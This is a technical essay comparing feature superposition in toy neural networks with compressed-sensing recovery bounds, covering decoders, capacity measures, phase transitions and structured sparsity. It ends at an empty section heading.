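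Borobia and colleagues use the distinction between approximate and rounded readings to explain two results about networks that compute with features in superposition over many layers. Hänni and others proved that a network of width m can handle about m^(3/2) on/off features, ignoring logarithms. Adler and Shavit reached nearly m². For a width of 4,096, these formulas give about 260,000 and 17 million features. In Hänni and others' construction, each computing layer leaves an error of about 1/√m, and the layer that corrects it tolerates at most about m^(1/4)/√n, where n is the number of features. The error stays within that limit only if n is at most about m^(3/2). Adler and Shavit's construction restores exact on/off values after each stage, so errors don't accumulate.

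Shi and colleagues argue that this can't be the whole explanation. Any linear reading with an error below 1/2 also becomes exact when rounded, and the two results cover different tasks and sets of inputs. Borobia and colleagues treat m^(3/2) as the limit of one proof and leave open whether other networks can exceed it.

### Decoders compared

The scalings below leave out constant factors and assume a suitable W. A random input has randomly chosen active features.

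| Decoder | Guarantee | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probes | Every strength to within a fixed error below 1/2, for every k-sparse input | k² log n is enough; (k²/log k) log(n/k) is necessary if n is large enough compared with k³ |
| Linear probes followed by a threshold or ReLU | Every on/off decision, for every k-sparse input | The same |
| ReLU(W^T W x + b) | Every on/off decision, for a random input | k log n is enough |
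| ReLU network with two hidden layers | Strengths to any chosen relative accuracy, for every k-sparse input | k log(n/k) is enough, but the second hidden layer may have to be enormous |
| Basis pursuit | Exact strengths, for every k-sparse input | k log(n/k) is enough and necessary |
| Any decoder, in exact arithmetic | Exact strengths, for every k-sparse input | 2k is enough and necessary |

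## How many features do toy models store, and how does that compare with the bounds?

If each feature is active 1% of the time, basis pursuit can recover about 19 non-negative features per dimension exactly. Large toy models can represent nearly as many, but at that density their one-step decoder misses about half of the variance in the features. The number of features that basis pursuit can recover and the number that toy models can represent grow in roughly the same way as features become rarer, so they are easy to confuse.

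### A limit taken from compressed sensing

Elhage and colleagues derived a limit on superposition by treating the toy model as a compressed-sensing decoder. They allow separate matrices for compressing (W) and reading (V), so the output is T(x) = ReLU(VWx + b). They prove that if W satisfies RIP for k-sparse vectors and T(x) lies within a small distance ε of x for all x, then m is at least a constant times k log(n/k).

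The proof turns the toy model into a decoder to which the lower bound of Do Ba and colleagues applies:

1. Compute T(x) from h, as the toy model does.
2. Keep the k largest entries and set the rest to zero. If ε is small enough, these entries give the support of x.
3. Among the vectors x' with this support that satisfy Wx' = h, take the one closest to the result of step 2. If x is k-sparse, this is x itself.

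With k = pn, the theorem becomes the linear rule derived earlier, n ≤ m/(c · p ln(1/p)) for some constant c. Elhage and colleagues interpret ln(1/p) as the information the layer must carry for each of the pn active features to indicate that it is active. They thought the linear growth was good news for anyone hoping to eliminate superposition, but noted that the limit rises steeply as features become rarer.

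The constant matters here too. At p = 0.01, the packing proof of Do Ba and colleagues, with C = 1, requires only about 0.9 dimensions per active feature, which would allow 110 features per dimension. This limit is weaker than the obvious requirement of at least one dimension per active feature.

### What does the recovery assumption add?

RIP already implies the theorem's conclusion, by an argument that doesn't involve the toy model's decoder. The argument uses a large family of on/off vectors like the one in the packing proof, but with k/2 active features each. The difference between any two of them is k-sparse, so RIP keeps their activation vectors well apart. It also keeps them all inside a ball of limited size. The number of well-separated points that fit in such a ball grows at most exponentially with m. The logarithm of the family's size is of order k log(n/k), so m must be at least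 of that order.

The recovery assumption also can't hold for literally every x, because different inputs can produce the same h. If we consider only k-sparse inputs, two problems remain:

- The strengths in the toy model range continuously from 0 to 1, so some active features are weaker than any fixed ε, and step 2 can lose them. Ivanitskiy and colleagues avoid this problem in their analysis by allowing only strengths of 0 and 1.
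- The bound of Do Ba and colleagues applies to decoders that also tolerate a tail of weak features. With such a tail, h is generally not a combination of any k columns, so step 3 has no solution.

Suppose instead that features are on or off and that the error is below 1/2 for every k-sparse input. Comparing each output with 1/2 then gives the right answer for every feature, so the theorem of Garg and colleagues on thresholded readouts applies. If n is large enough, m must grow almost as fast as k². This version of the recovery assumption alone therefore gives a stronger bound than the k log(n/k) that RIP alone gives.

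Trained toy models often satisfy neither assumption. Training leaves some features' columns of W close to zero, so W shrinks an input containing only one of those features almost to zero, which violates RIP. Training also puts many features in antipodal pairs, whose opposite directions can cancel. The theorem therefore doesn't limit how many features a trained toy model can represent.

### A feature's share of a dimension

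To describe how trained models divide up their dimensions, Elhage and colleagues define the dimensionality of feature i as

D_i = ‖w_i‖⁴ / (the sum over all j of ⟨w_i, w_j⟩²).

The sum includes j = i, so D_i lies between 0 and 1. It is 1 if w_i is perpendicular to every other direction, 1/2 for each member of an antipodal pair that is perpendicular to all the other directions, and 0 for a feature with no direction. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, call the same quantity capacity. They note that it is also the squared correlation between x_i and its direct reading, the i-th entry of W^T W x.

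These shares add up to at most m. The sum in the denominator equals w_i^T (WW^T) w_i, and if W has rank m, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

‖w_i‖⁴ ≤ [w_i^T (WW^T) w_i] · [w_i^T (WW^T)^(−1) w_i].

The last factor is the leverage ℓ_i defined earlier, so D_i ≤ ℓ_i. The leverages add up to m, so the shares D_i add up to at most m. They reach m when every w_i is an eigenvector of WW^T, which happens when the directions fall into mutually perpendicular groups that each fill their own subspace evenly. Scherlis and colleagues find this block structure in every matrix that uses its full capacity.

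We can't work out how many features a layer holds from the total of the shares. Three directions at 120 degrees have shares of 2/3 each and five directions in a pentagon have shares of 2/5 each, so both sets add up to 2. In toy models trained for *The Signs Were Always There* (2026), the shares added up to 5 with 16 or 17 features in five dimensions, and to 20 with 41 to 46 features in 20 dimensions.

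We also can't tell from a feature's individual share whether it is recoverable. Two features with identical directions each have a share of 1/2, and no decoder can tell them apart. The features in an antipodal pair also have a share of 1/2 each, but ReLU can usually recover them. A feature whose direction has length 0.001 and is perpendicular to all the others has a share of 1, but the toy model's decoder multiplies it by a millionth. Shi and colleagues therefore argue that overlap and recovery need separate tests.

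### Small models: pairs, triangles and pentagons

Elhage and colleagues trained models with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions at many levels of sparsity. They estimated the number of represented features by summing the squared lengths of all the feature directions, since the length is about 1 for a represented feature and near 0 for an ignored one. As features became rarer, the number of represented features per dimension stayed at one for a while, and then at two over a wide range of sparsity, where the features formed antipodal pairs.

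Beyond the pairs, the shares of individual features clustered at a few fractions:

| Arrangement | Share of a dimension | Features per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron (4 features in 3 dimensions) | 3/4 | 1.33 |
| Triangle (3 in 2) | 2/3 | 1.5 |
| Antipodal pair (2 in 1) | 1/2 | 2 |
| Pentagon (5 in 2) | 2/5 | 2.5 |
| Square antiprism (8 in 3) | 3/8 | 2.67 |

When five features are stored in three dimensions, three form a triangle in a plane and the other two form a pair along the perpendicular line, so the features don't share the space equally. Elhage and colleagues found that doubling the number of dimensions doubled the number of represented features, as long as there were many more features than dimensions. They suspected that the neat geometry was at least partly peculiar to the toy model.

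Pairs are so effective because the two features interfere only when both are active, which has probability p². In that case, each output is wrong by the smaller of the two strengths, whose square averages 1/6 for strengths drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The squared error is therefore p²/6 per feature, while ignoring a feature gives an error of about p/3. Storing features in pairs loses only a fraction p/2 of the variance, or 0.5% at p = 0.01.

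The squared lengths are a less reliable guide when features are packed more densely. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* uses their sum divided by m as a baseline measure of superposition, but notes that Elhage and colleagues did not intend it as a general measure. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) trained a model with 160 features in 20 dimensions at p = 0.01. The squared lengths averaged 1.40, so this measure gives 11.2 features per dimension when there are only eight.

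Bal reports a dimensionality of about 0.08 for every feature and describes the arrangement as a third regime, "diffuse sharing". But the formula in the paper leaves out a factor of ‖w_i‖². Restoring it gives a dimensionality of about 0.11, close to the 0.125 that each feature would have if all 160 shared the 20 dimensions evenly. The omission also explains why every feature appears to have a dimension of its own when the features are always active, which is impossible with 160 features in 20 dimensions.

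The model reconstructs its input fairly well, with a squared error of 0.136 per input. Always predicting each feature's mean would give an error of 0.53, so the model leaves about 26% of the variance unexplained. An average input has 1.6 active features. For large random matrices of this shape, basis pursuit would exactly recover up to about five active features per 20 dimensions, though the threshold is less sharp in a layer this small.

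### Large models: every feature alike

An even arrangement like Bal's becomes easier to analyse with thousands of equally common features. In *The Persian Rug*, Cowsik, Dolev and Infanger (2024) trained models with up to 8,192 features and separate matrices for compressing and reading. The features became more alike as the models got larger. With 512 features at p = 0.045, for example, the diagonal entries of the combined matrix VW were 1.29 ± 0.01 and the biases were −0.18 ± 0.01.

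Each reading also contains interference from many other features, and the sum of many small terms is close to Gaussian. Each output is then

ReLU(a(x_i + ν) + b),

where ν is Gaussian noise with variance σ². Training can choose a and b freely, but σ² can't be smaller than

(p/3 − p²/4)(n/m − 1).

The first factor is the variance of one feature. The second comes from the rank of VW, by the argument given earlier for linear probes.

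Cowsik and colleagues then built a matrix that reaches this minimum, using m randomly chosen rows of a Hadamard matrix. After they tuned a and b, its loss matched that of the trained models, so the fine details of the trained weights hardly affect the loss.

With very few dimensions per feature, the loss is about p/3 per feature, no better than ignoring them all. Once m/n is well above p, the loss falls to about p²n/m, up to logarithmic factors. It never reaches zero, because the decoder receives only the sum x_i + ν and can't separate the two terms. Cowsik and colleagues prove that no other function applied to each reading separately improves on this scaling by more than logarithmic factors. They contrast this with convex optimisation, which achieves exact reconstruction.

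### When training leaves features out

Cowsik and colleagues' solution treats all features alike, but a model with too few dimensions does better to drop some of them. In *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) trained toy models with 10,000 features, 50 of them active on average, and varied the width m. At small widths the features split into two groups, one with directions of substantial length and one with directions of almost zero length, even though the features were statistically identical. As m grew, more features joined the represented group until it contained all of them. At every width the models represented more features than they had dimensions.

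We can see where the split comes from by asking how much variance each dimension captures. Let r be the number of represented features. When features are rare and their strengths are spread evenly from zero upwards, Guo and colleagues' approximation for the loss implies that each represented feature misses a fraction

½ · (r/m) · p ln(1/p)

of its variance. Representing one more feature captures some of that feature's variance but adds interference to all the others. The variance captured per dimension is proportional to

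(r/m) · [1 − ½ (r/m) p ln(1/p)],

which is largest at r/m = 1/(p ln(1/p)). If there are more features per dimension than that, it is best to leave the rest out. Representing all of them requires

m = pn ln(1/p) = k ln(n/k),

with k = pn. This is the compressed-sensing formula with a constant of 1. (Other distributions of strengths would change the constant.) Guo and colleagues point out the match, and their experiments support the scaling. But at this width, by the same approximation, each feature still misses half of its variance.

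At p = 0.01, the formula gives about 22 represented features per dimension, but it comes from a small-bias expansion that is inaccurate at such high density. Minimising the loss numerically with the same Gaussian noise gives about 17 features per dimension, with 52% of their variance missing.

Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026), in *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, prove limits for a related model. It has no bias, its feature strengths can be positive or negative, and it replaces ReLU with an odd power t^q. They measure how much lower the model's squared error is than the error from always outputting zero. Without superposition, the reduction is of order pm. With superposition, it can reach order pm^q, as if the layer stored m^q features, but they prove this only for p up to about m^(−q). In that range, at most about one of the m^q features is active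 on average. For q = 3 and p = 0.01, the range includes only layers with up to four dimensions, and for wider layers the upper and lower limits are far apart.

They also prove that, for a broad class of strength distributions, the reduction is at most a constant times m, no matter how many features there are. The proof holds even if the decoder knows which features are active, so the bound also applies to basis pursuit. A layer can therefore keep adding directions for new features, but the variance it captures stays bounded.

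### The numbers side by side

We compare the decoders at p = 0.01, with strengths drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The minimum of the statistical-dimension formula for non-negative strengths, at t ≈ 1.72, gives a threshold of 0.0522 dimensions per feature, or 19.2 features per dimension. In 4,096 dimensions, that is about 78,000 features, with about 780 active at once.

The table gives the share of variance each decoder misses. The toy-model column uses the Gaussian formula with the best choice of a and b.

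| Features per dimension | Best linear decoder | Toy model | Basis pursuit, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 3% | 0% |
| 4 | 75% | 9% | 0% |
| 8 | 88% | 23% | 0% |
| 17 | 94% | 52% | 0% |
| 30 | 97% | 73%, with about 13 of every 30 features left out | Exact recovery fails |

Bal's model missed 26% at eight features per dimension, close to the formula's 23%, even though the model has only 20 dimensions. At two features per dimension the formula predicts too many misses, since antipodal pairs miss only 0.5%. Their interference is nearly always zero, so it isn't Gaussian.

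The toy model represents 17 features per dimension, close to the 19 that basis pursuit can recover, but the match is partly a coincidence. In the limit of very rare features, the best number of features to represent under the Gaussian formula is about 1.5 times the number basis pursuit can recover.

### Why a represented feature may not be recovered

Training minimises squared error, so a feature is worth representing whenever even a poor estimate gives a lower error than no estimate. At 17 features per dimension, the best bias is so negative that a feature usually needs a strength above about 0.5 to produce any output. In 4,096 dimensions, about 700 of the 70,000 represented features would be active on a typical input. The decoder would give a positive output for about 330 of them and for about 800 inactive features. Many of these false outputs are small, so the squared error is still lower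 than if the model ignored the features.

The count is much lower under the stricter standard that every decision be right on 99% of inputs. If features are either on or off, with 4,096 dimensions, evenly spread directions and Gaussian interference, a single step with the best cut-off meets this standard up to about 2.3 features per dimension. Basis pursuit's threshold is still about 19, because it doesn't depend on the features' strengths.

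The difference comes from the weights as well as the decoder, since weights that are good for squared error can be bad for exact recovery. Suppose a layer with 4,096 dimensions stores 8,192 features in antipodal pairs, with p = 0.01. On about 34% of inputs, both members of at least one pair are active. They partly cancel, and no decoder can recover their strengths from h. With random directions, basis pursuit would recover essentially every input, because only about 80 features are active, far below the threshold of about 2,300. The toy model still does better with pairs, because a rare large error on two features adds little to the average squared error.

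Differences in importance reduce the count further. In the quadratic model of Scherlis and colleagues, extra capacity goes to whichever feature reduces the loss most. Features above a certain importance λ get a whole dimension, and features below 2λ/(K − 1) get nothing, where K is the kurtosis, a measure of how heavy-tailed a feature's values are. A feature that takes one of two opposite values a fraction p of the time and is 0 otherwise has K = 1/p. At p = 0.01, features with importance between about λ/50 and λ can share dimensions. When p is 1/3 or more, no features share.

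In Bal's ReLU model with 32 features, eight dimensions and p = 0.05, each feature was 10% less important than the one before. The trained model represented the 22 most important features and dropped the other ten. That is 2.75 features per dimension. Basis pursuit's threshold at this sparsity is about six features per dimension for large random matrices, which would be enough for all 32. Guo and colleagues found a similar order when features differed in frequency. The rarest features were the last to gain a direction as the width increased.

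## Are the sharp changes in toy models the same phase transition?

Toy models and basis pursuit both change abruptly as features become rarer, but the evidence suggests that these are two different transitions. In a toy model, training starts to store a feature that it previously left out, whereas the Donoho–Tanner curve marks where a decoder starts to recover whole vectors. In large models, the widths at which the two transitions occur scale the same way with n and k, which makes them look more alike than they are.

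### Two features competing for one dimension

Elhage and colleagues isolated the change in the smallest possible case, with two features and one dimension. They fixed the first feature's importance at 1 and varied the second's from 0.1 to 10. They also varied the probability that a feature is active, from 1 down to 0.01. For each setting they trained ten models, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the rest. As these settings changed, the second feature switched abruptly between having no weight, sharing the dimension and having the dimension to itself.

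They compared these results with three fixed solutions simple enough to analyse exactly. We can derive the losses for strengths spread evenly between 0 and 1:

- W = (1, 0) drops the second feature. The best constant guess for its strength is the mean, p/2, which leaves an error equal to its variance, V = p/3 − p²/4. The loss is I · V.
- W = (0, 1) drops the first feature instead, and the loss is V.
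- W = (1, −1) stores the features in opposite directions. As calculated earlier, this leaves a squared error of p²/6 per feature, all of it from inputs with both features active, so the loss is (1 + I)p²/6.

Setting the losses equal shows that storing both features is best when I lies between

2p/(4 − 5p) and (4 − 5p)/(2p).

At p = 0.01, this range runs from 0.005 to 198. At p = 0.5 it runs only from 0.67 to 1.5, and at p = 4/7 it closes. When features are more common than that, the best of the three solutions keeps the more important feature. The lowest loss is continuous across each boundary, but its slope jumps because a different solution becomes the best, which physicists call a first-order transition.

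With three features in two dimensions, the third feature can share a dimension with one of the others, or have its own while the other two share. If the first two features have importance 1 and p is below 4/7, the third shares a dimension when its importance I is between 2p/(4 − 5p) and 1, and gets its own when I is above 1.

### What happens when the weights can vary

Training can produce weights other than 0, 1 and −1. In a comment published with the paper by Elhage and colleagues, Tom McGrath of DeepMind calculated the exact loss for every pair of weights, leaving out the biases. He found that the best weights often differ from those in the fixed solutions and can vary smoothly with p. He used this to explain why the trained models' phase diagram is blurry near the point where its three regions meet.

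For rare features we can see how much of the jump survives. Let the first weight be 1 and the second −v. If p and I are both small, the part of the loss that depends on v is approximately

I(p/3)(1 − v²)² + p²(v²/3 − v³/6).

The first term is the error on the second feature when it is active alone, and the second term is the interference it causes in the first feature. The best v is zero until I reaches about 0.43p, then jumps to 0.59. It climbs to 0.75 at I = 0.5p and 0.92 at I = p. The transition is still first-order, but the feature first appears with only part of its eventual weight.

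McGrath also found a regime he named "confused feature". When both features are common and important, the best weights are close to (1/√2, 1/√2), so the features share a direction and each output is the average of the two strengths. At equal importance, this solution has a loss of p/3 − p²/4, which is lower than that of the best opposite-direction solution above p ≈ 0.58. At that point, the second weight jumps from about −1.06 to 0.71.

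This regime seems to depend on leaving out the biases. Without them, the outputs can reflect the average strength of a feature only through h, and averaging the two features does that well. If both biases are p/2, the opposite-direction solution with weights (1/√2, −1/√2) has exactly the same loss before the ReLU as the confused solution. Some of its outputs are negative, and the ReLU replaces them with zero, which is always closer to the true strength. So for equally important features, the opposite-direction solution has the lower loss for every p below 1.

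Larger models also switch between arrangements. Elhage and colleagues stored five features in two dimensions as a pentagon, with p = 0.05, and gradually made one feature rarer. The pentagon stretched smoothly until that feature was about 2.5 times rarer than the others. Beyond that point, it was better to drop the feature and store the other four as two opposite pairs. Gradient descent often got stuck in the worse arrangement. McGrath also found settings with two separate minima, and in some of these, far fewer starting points led to the better one. A trained model can therefore appear to switch at a different point from where the best arrangement changes.

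### The two transitions side by side

Elhage and colleagues called the parallel with compressed sensing "suspicious" and listed the connection as an open question. They noted that the compressed-sensing transition concerns the entire vector, while the changes in their toy models concern individual features and neurons. The table lists the other differences.

| | Toy model with two features | Donoho–Tanner transition |
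|---|---|---|
| What varies | How rare the features are, and their relative importance | Dimensions per feature, and active features per dimension |
| What changes | The weight that training gives one feature | The chance of recovering the whole vector |
| Feature directions W | Training chooses them again for each setting | Random and fixed |
| Small sizes | Already abrupt with two features | Gradual, and abrupt only in the limit of large sizes |
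| Decoder | One ReLU step, which also shapes W during training | Basis pursuit, which has no effect on W |
| Distribution of strengths | Moves the boundary | Makes no difference without noise |

Even when W is fixed, the number of active features at which recovery fails depends on the decoder. In the running example with random directions, a one-step decoder can read each feature as on or off using a cut-off of 1/2. If we treat the interference as Gaussian, its chance of getting every feature right falls from 99% with 32 active features to 1% with about 52. Basis pursuit on the same matrix fails at about 370. Both decoders have a fairly sharp transition, so a sharp change in a toy model isn't in itself evidence of the Donoho–Tanner transition.

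### A transition in large toy models

The closest link so far is the change that Guo and colleagues found between toy models that drop some features and wider models that store them all. Unlike the two-feature change, it becomes strictly sharp only in the limit where m and k are large and n is much larger than both. The fraction of stored features rises continuously to 1, even though each feature is either stored or almost entirely dropped.

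The critical width has the same k log(n/k) scaling as basis pursuit. In experiments with 10,000 features, the transitions measured at different values of k lined up when the width was divided by this quantity. The paper also notes a second interpretation, citing Ivanitskiy and colleagues, in which the width where training stops storing every feature is also the width where one thresholding step can no longer decode a fixed set of directions. But the relevant theorem only shows that one step can recover random sets of up to order m/log n features, which doesn't locate a boundary precisely enough to show that the two widths coincide.

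The shared scaling has a simpler explanation. The interference in each reading has a variance of about k/m. A threshold that excludes most of the n inactive features has to be about √(2 ln(n/k)) standard deviations high, and an active feature has to exceed it to be detected. Both requirements can hold only if m is at least of order k ln(n/k). The same trade-off arises on each pass of approximate message passing, so very different decoders and objectives can produce the same logarithm.

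Guo and colleagues also trained a version of the model that can't drop features, because every direction must have the same length. This version has no transition between partial and full storage, but its loss curve bends in much the same way as the original's. This suggests that the bend comes mainly from interference, and that an unconstrained model responds to the interference by dropping features.

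The two boundaries also differ numerically. As calculated earlier, large toy models store up to about 17 features per dimension at p = 0.01, where basis pursuit recovers 19. For extremely rare features, the models store about 1.5 times as many as basis pursuit recovers. The curves therefore cross somewhere below p = 0.01, so a match at one value of p would be little evidence that the two transitions are the same.

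### Does anything like universality hold?

The Donoho–Tanner curve stays the same for many kinds of random matrix, but the boundaries in toy models mostly change with the activation function, strength distribution or loss.

Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, replicated the phase diagrams of Elhage and colleagues and reported that they looked quite different with other activation functions. The two-feature case shows why they might differ. Without a ReLU, storing the two features in opposite directions creates an error whenever either is active, so it has no advantage over dropping one. A cubic activation, t³, doesn't help in one dimension either if features are rare and can take either sign, because cubing leaves full-size interference unchanged. It helps in many dimensions, where overlaps are small and cubing makes them much smaller.

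Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner proved that when the activation function is an odd power t^q and features are very rare, the benefit of superposition is of order pm^q, where p is the probability that a feature is active and m is the number of dimensions. The exponent of m therefore depends on the activation function. Their upper and lower bounds match only for p up to about m^(−q), which in ten dimensions is 0.001 for a cubic and 0.00001 for a fifth power. For more common features, neither the bounds nor their numerical results for cubics in 10 and 15 dimensions determine the scaling.

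The distribution of strengths can change the type of transition. If each feature is either on or off, the part of the two-feature loss that depends on v becomes Ip(1 − v²)² + p²v². The best v² is then 1 − p/(2I), so the second feature's weight grows smoothly from zero at I = p/2. Strengths spread between 0 and 1 produce a jump because the first feature is sometimes very weak, and the ReLU then limits the error by keeping the output from falling below zero.

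The arrangement of three equally important features in two dimensions that gives the lowest loss also depends on how the feature strengths are distributed. When strengths are spread out and features are rare, an opposite pair plus a separate feature has a loss of about p²/3, compared with 3p²/8 for a triangle. When features are on/off, the triangle has the lower loss, 3p²/2 compared with 2p².

The logarithmic scaling may be more robust, but Guo and colleagues found that the constant depends on the distribution. For strengths with mean 1 and standard deviation σ, their asymptotic formula for the critical width is

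m ≈ [4σ²/(1 + σ²)] · k ln(n/k).

The constant of 1 quoted earlier comes from strengths spread evenly between 0 and 2. For less variable strengths, the formula predicts a smaller critical width, but the trained models needed a larger one. Solving the approximation numerically gives the right trend. The simple formula requires ln(n/k) to be very large, which the paper acknowledges experiments can't achieve.

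They also varied how often different features are active. With frequencies proportional to 1/rank^a, features still split into stored and dropped groups for a up to about 1. At a = 2 the lengths varied continuously, with no clear transition. Word frequencies in English follow this pattern with an exponent close to 1, near the upper end of the range where the split persisted, so it isn't obvious that a language model's features would split into two groups.

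Bal varied both p and the number of features per dimension in models with 20 dimensions. The score in the published results omits a factor, as noted earlier, so the results may not show, as they appear to, when features stop having dimensions of their own. If the rows of W are perpendicular and have length one, all features score 1 however much they overlap. McGrath's confused features also score 1. High scores are therefore consistent with the solutions a linear model would find, and lower scores show when training has moved away from those solutions.

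| Probability p that a feature is active | 2 features per dimension | 4 features per dimension | 8 features per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.7 | 26% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.4 | 2% | 51% | 47% |
| 0.2 or less | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The table gives the share of features with a score above 0.9. The change happens at a higher p with two features per dimension than with four, but four and eight give similar results. This fits Elhage and colleagues' observation that the total number of features stops mattering once it greatly exceeds the number of dimensions.

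Whether the transition exists can depend on the loss function. Suppose the loss counts errors only on active features, so false outputs for inactive features are not penalized. A linear model can then give both features a weight of 1 and output x_1 + x_2 for each. It is penalized only when both are active, so for rare features its loss is of order p² instead of p. By this measure the model has stored both features in one dimension, even though no decoder could tell from h which one was active. Guo and colleagues leave open whether their transition persists under other losses and architectures.

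### An experiment that could connect them

To connect the two transitions, researchers would have to train toy models and apply several decoders to each W. They could fix p and increase n and m together, at several ratios of n to m. For each trained W, they would record how many features it stores, how often the model's own ReLU step identifies the active features, and how often basis pursuit or approximate message passing recovers the input exactly. The test inputs should use only stored features, since every decoder fails on a feature with no direction. Random matrices of the same shape would serve as a control.

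If there is a single transition, training should begin to drop features at the width where decoding begins to fail, and both changes should sharpen as n grows. The researchers should repeat the test with on/off strengths. This change leaves basis pursuit's threshold for the random matrices the same, so any shift in the trained models' boundary would have to come from training. They would also need to test several values of p, because the curves cross.

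Guo and colleagues have done part of this by increasing n at a fixed p. The loss appeared to approach a limit that depends on m/n. However, they used the version with equal lengths, which can't drop features, and they didn't try other decoders.

Stopping training too early can make a model look as if it has changed phase. Bal first trained models with 20 features and 20 dimensions for 1,500 steps. At p = 0.01, about 82% of features seemed to be in superposition, although each could have had its own dimension. After 8,000 steps, none were. Rare features appear in few training batches, so a model needs more steps to learn them.

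In the earlier example of 8,192 features stored in opposite pairs at p = 0.01, every decoder fails on about 34% of inputs. With ten times as many features and dimensions, the failure rate rises to 98%, whereas basis pursuit with random directions would become more reliable as the layer grew. If training finds the pairs, it therefore produces a matrix on which whole-vector recovery fails far inside the region where the Donoho–Tanner curve predicts success.

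## What changes when features come in groups or are correlated?

If features are active in groups, far fewer combinations of active features are possible, and a decoder that uses the grouping needs fewer dimensions. In the running example, grouping the million features into blocks of ten lowers the recovery threshold from about 1,310 dimensions to about 400. But correlated features can interfere more, because their interference may not average out. Training adapts W to the correlations, which helps on familiar inputs but can make unfamiliar ones unrecoverable.

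### Fewer supports to tell apart

The proof that random matrices satisfy RIP adds up a failure probability over every possible support. Suppose only A supports can occur. The difference between two such inputs has its non-zero entries in the union of two allowed supports, and there are at most A² of these unions. With that count in the earlier proof, a Gaussian matrix roughly preserves the lengths of all these differences, with high probability, once m is somewhat larger than

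[2 ln A + 2k ln(12/η)] / c(η/2).

The number of dimensions is therefore of order k + ln A. *Model-Based Compressive Sensing* (Baraniuk, Cevher and colleagues, 2008) builds its theory on this result, which it credits to Blumensath and Davies. If every set of k features is allowed, ln A is about k ln(n/k), and we get the usual rule back.

In the simplest structure, features come in fixed blocks of J, and each block is either entirely active or entirely inactive. If k/J of the n/J blocks are active, m is of order k + (k/J) ln(n/k). The first term is larger once J exceeds ln(n/k), which is about 9 in the running example.

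In a tree, a feature can be active only if its parent is. The wavelet coefficients of an image roughly follow this pattern, because an edge produces a large coefficient at a fine scale and at the coarser scales that cover the same spot. A language model's features might form a similar hierarchy, with "poodle" below "dog" and "dog" below "animal". If every feature has two children, we can describe the support by starting at the root and recording, for each active feature, which of its children are active. That takes two bits per active feature, so there are at most 4^k supports however large n is, and m need only be of order k. *Generalizing CoSaMP to Signals from a Union of Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2017) obtains the same scalings for blocks and trees from Gaussian width, which is closely related to statistical dimension.

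The table gives the counts for 100 active features out of a million.

| Which features can be active together | Possible supports | Bits to identify one |
|---|---|---|
| Any 100 | 10^442 | 1,468 |
| A tree with ten children per feature | at most 10^137 | at most 455 |
| A tree with two children per feature | at most 10^57 | at most 189 |
| Ten blocks of ten | 3 × 10^43 | 144 |
| One block of 100 | 10,000 | 13 |

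Unequal frequencies help less. If features are independent, with frequencies inversely proportional to rank and 100 active on average, a typical support takes about 900 bits to identify.

The constants in the proof remain too large for the bound to be practical. For blocks of ten, the formula above still requires about 180,000 dimensions, down from 500,000, because the term 2k ln(12/η) doesn't shrink.

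### The decoder has to know the structure

Structure doesn't help ordinary basis pursuit in the typical case. For a Gaussian matrix, every face of the cross-polytope with k corners has the same chance of surviving, since relabelling features or flipping their signs doesn't change the distribution of W. Restricting the inputs to some of the faces doesn't change that chance. Zhang and Liu (2024) make this point in *Phase Transitions with Structured Sparsity* and note that only the strong, worst-case threshold can change, because fewer faces have to survive.

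Baraniuk, Cevher and colleagues therefore change the decoder. They start from CoSaMP, a greedy algorithm that repeatedly guesses a support and fits the strengths to it. Each pass of their version has four steps:

1. Take the inner product of the residual with every column of W.
2. Find the two allowed supports that together capture most of the result, and add them to the current support.
3. Fit strengths on this enlarged support by least squares.
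4. Keep the best approximation that has a single allowed support, and compute the new residual.

The standard algorithm keeps the largest entries in steps 2 and 4. If W satisfies RIP with a constant of at most 0.1 for sums of four structured vectors, each pass halves the error until it reaches about 15 times the length of the noise.

Baraniuk, Cevher and colleagues tested the tree-based decoder on 1,024-entry signals, each made of five cubic curves joined at random points. Recovery was nearly perfect with 3k measurements, while standard CoSaMP needed 5k. Doubling the signal length raised the number CoSaMP needed by about k and left the tree-based decoder's requirement unchanged, as the theory predicts. They also tested a signal with six active blocks of 64 entries, using 960 measurements, or 2.5 per non-zero entry. The standard decoder's result had false non-zero entries, and its true ones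 were too small. The block-based decoder did clearly better.

### How far the phase transition moves

The block version of basis pursuit minimises the sum of the blocks' Euclidean norms instead of the sum of absolute values. Stojnic (2009), in *Block-length dependent thresholds in block-sparse compressed sensing*, derived lower bounds on the number of active blocks it can recover, as a function of block length. He then proved matching upper bounds in *Optimality of ℓ2/ℓ1-optimization block-length dependent thresholds* (2013), so the thresholds are exact for large random problems.

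We can calculate them from the rule of Donoho and colleagues that the threshold equals the worst-case error of the best denoiser. For blocks, the denoiser shortens each block by t and sets blocks shorter than t to zero. The threshold is the minimum over t of

(k/J)(J + t²) + ((n − k)/J) · E[(R − t)₊²],

where R is the length of a vector of J independent standard Gaussian numbers, and the subscript + means that negative values count as zero. With J = 1 this is the earlier formula for strengths of either sign.

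When 1% of features are active, the threshold is 6.1 dimensions per active feature without blocks and 2.8 with blocks of ten. Donoho and colleagues prove that it approaches about 2 as the blocks get longer. In the running example, a much smaller fraction of features is active, so blocks lower the threshold by a larger factor. It falls from 1,310 dimensions to about 400 with blocks of ten, and to about 245 if the 100 active features form a single block.

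The threshold stops at two dimensions per active feature, although one should be enough for very long blocks. The extra dimension is needed because the denoiser also shortens the active blocks, and that error doesn't go away. Donoho and colleagues replace the denoiser with the James–Stein estimator, which shrinks long blocks much less, and the threshold then approaches one dimension per active feature. This limit is of little use for very rare features, because James–Stein leaves a squared error of about 1 on every inactive block. With 10,000 blocks of 100 features, it would therefore need about 10,000 dimensions.

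A plausible pattern in a network is a few active groups with a few active features in each. Blocks in which every feature is active at once are unlikely. *Structured Compressed Sensing* (2011) describes a decoder for signals with few active groups and few active features within them. It penalises both the Euclidean norm of each group's activations and the absolute values of the individual activations.

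### When interference stops averaging out

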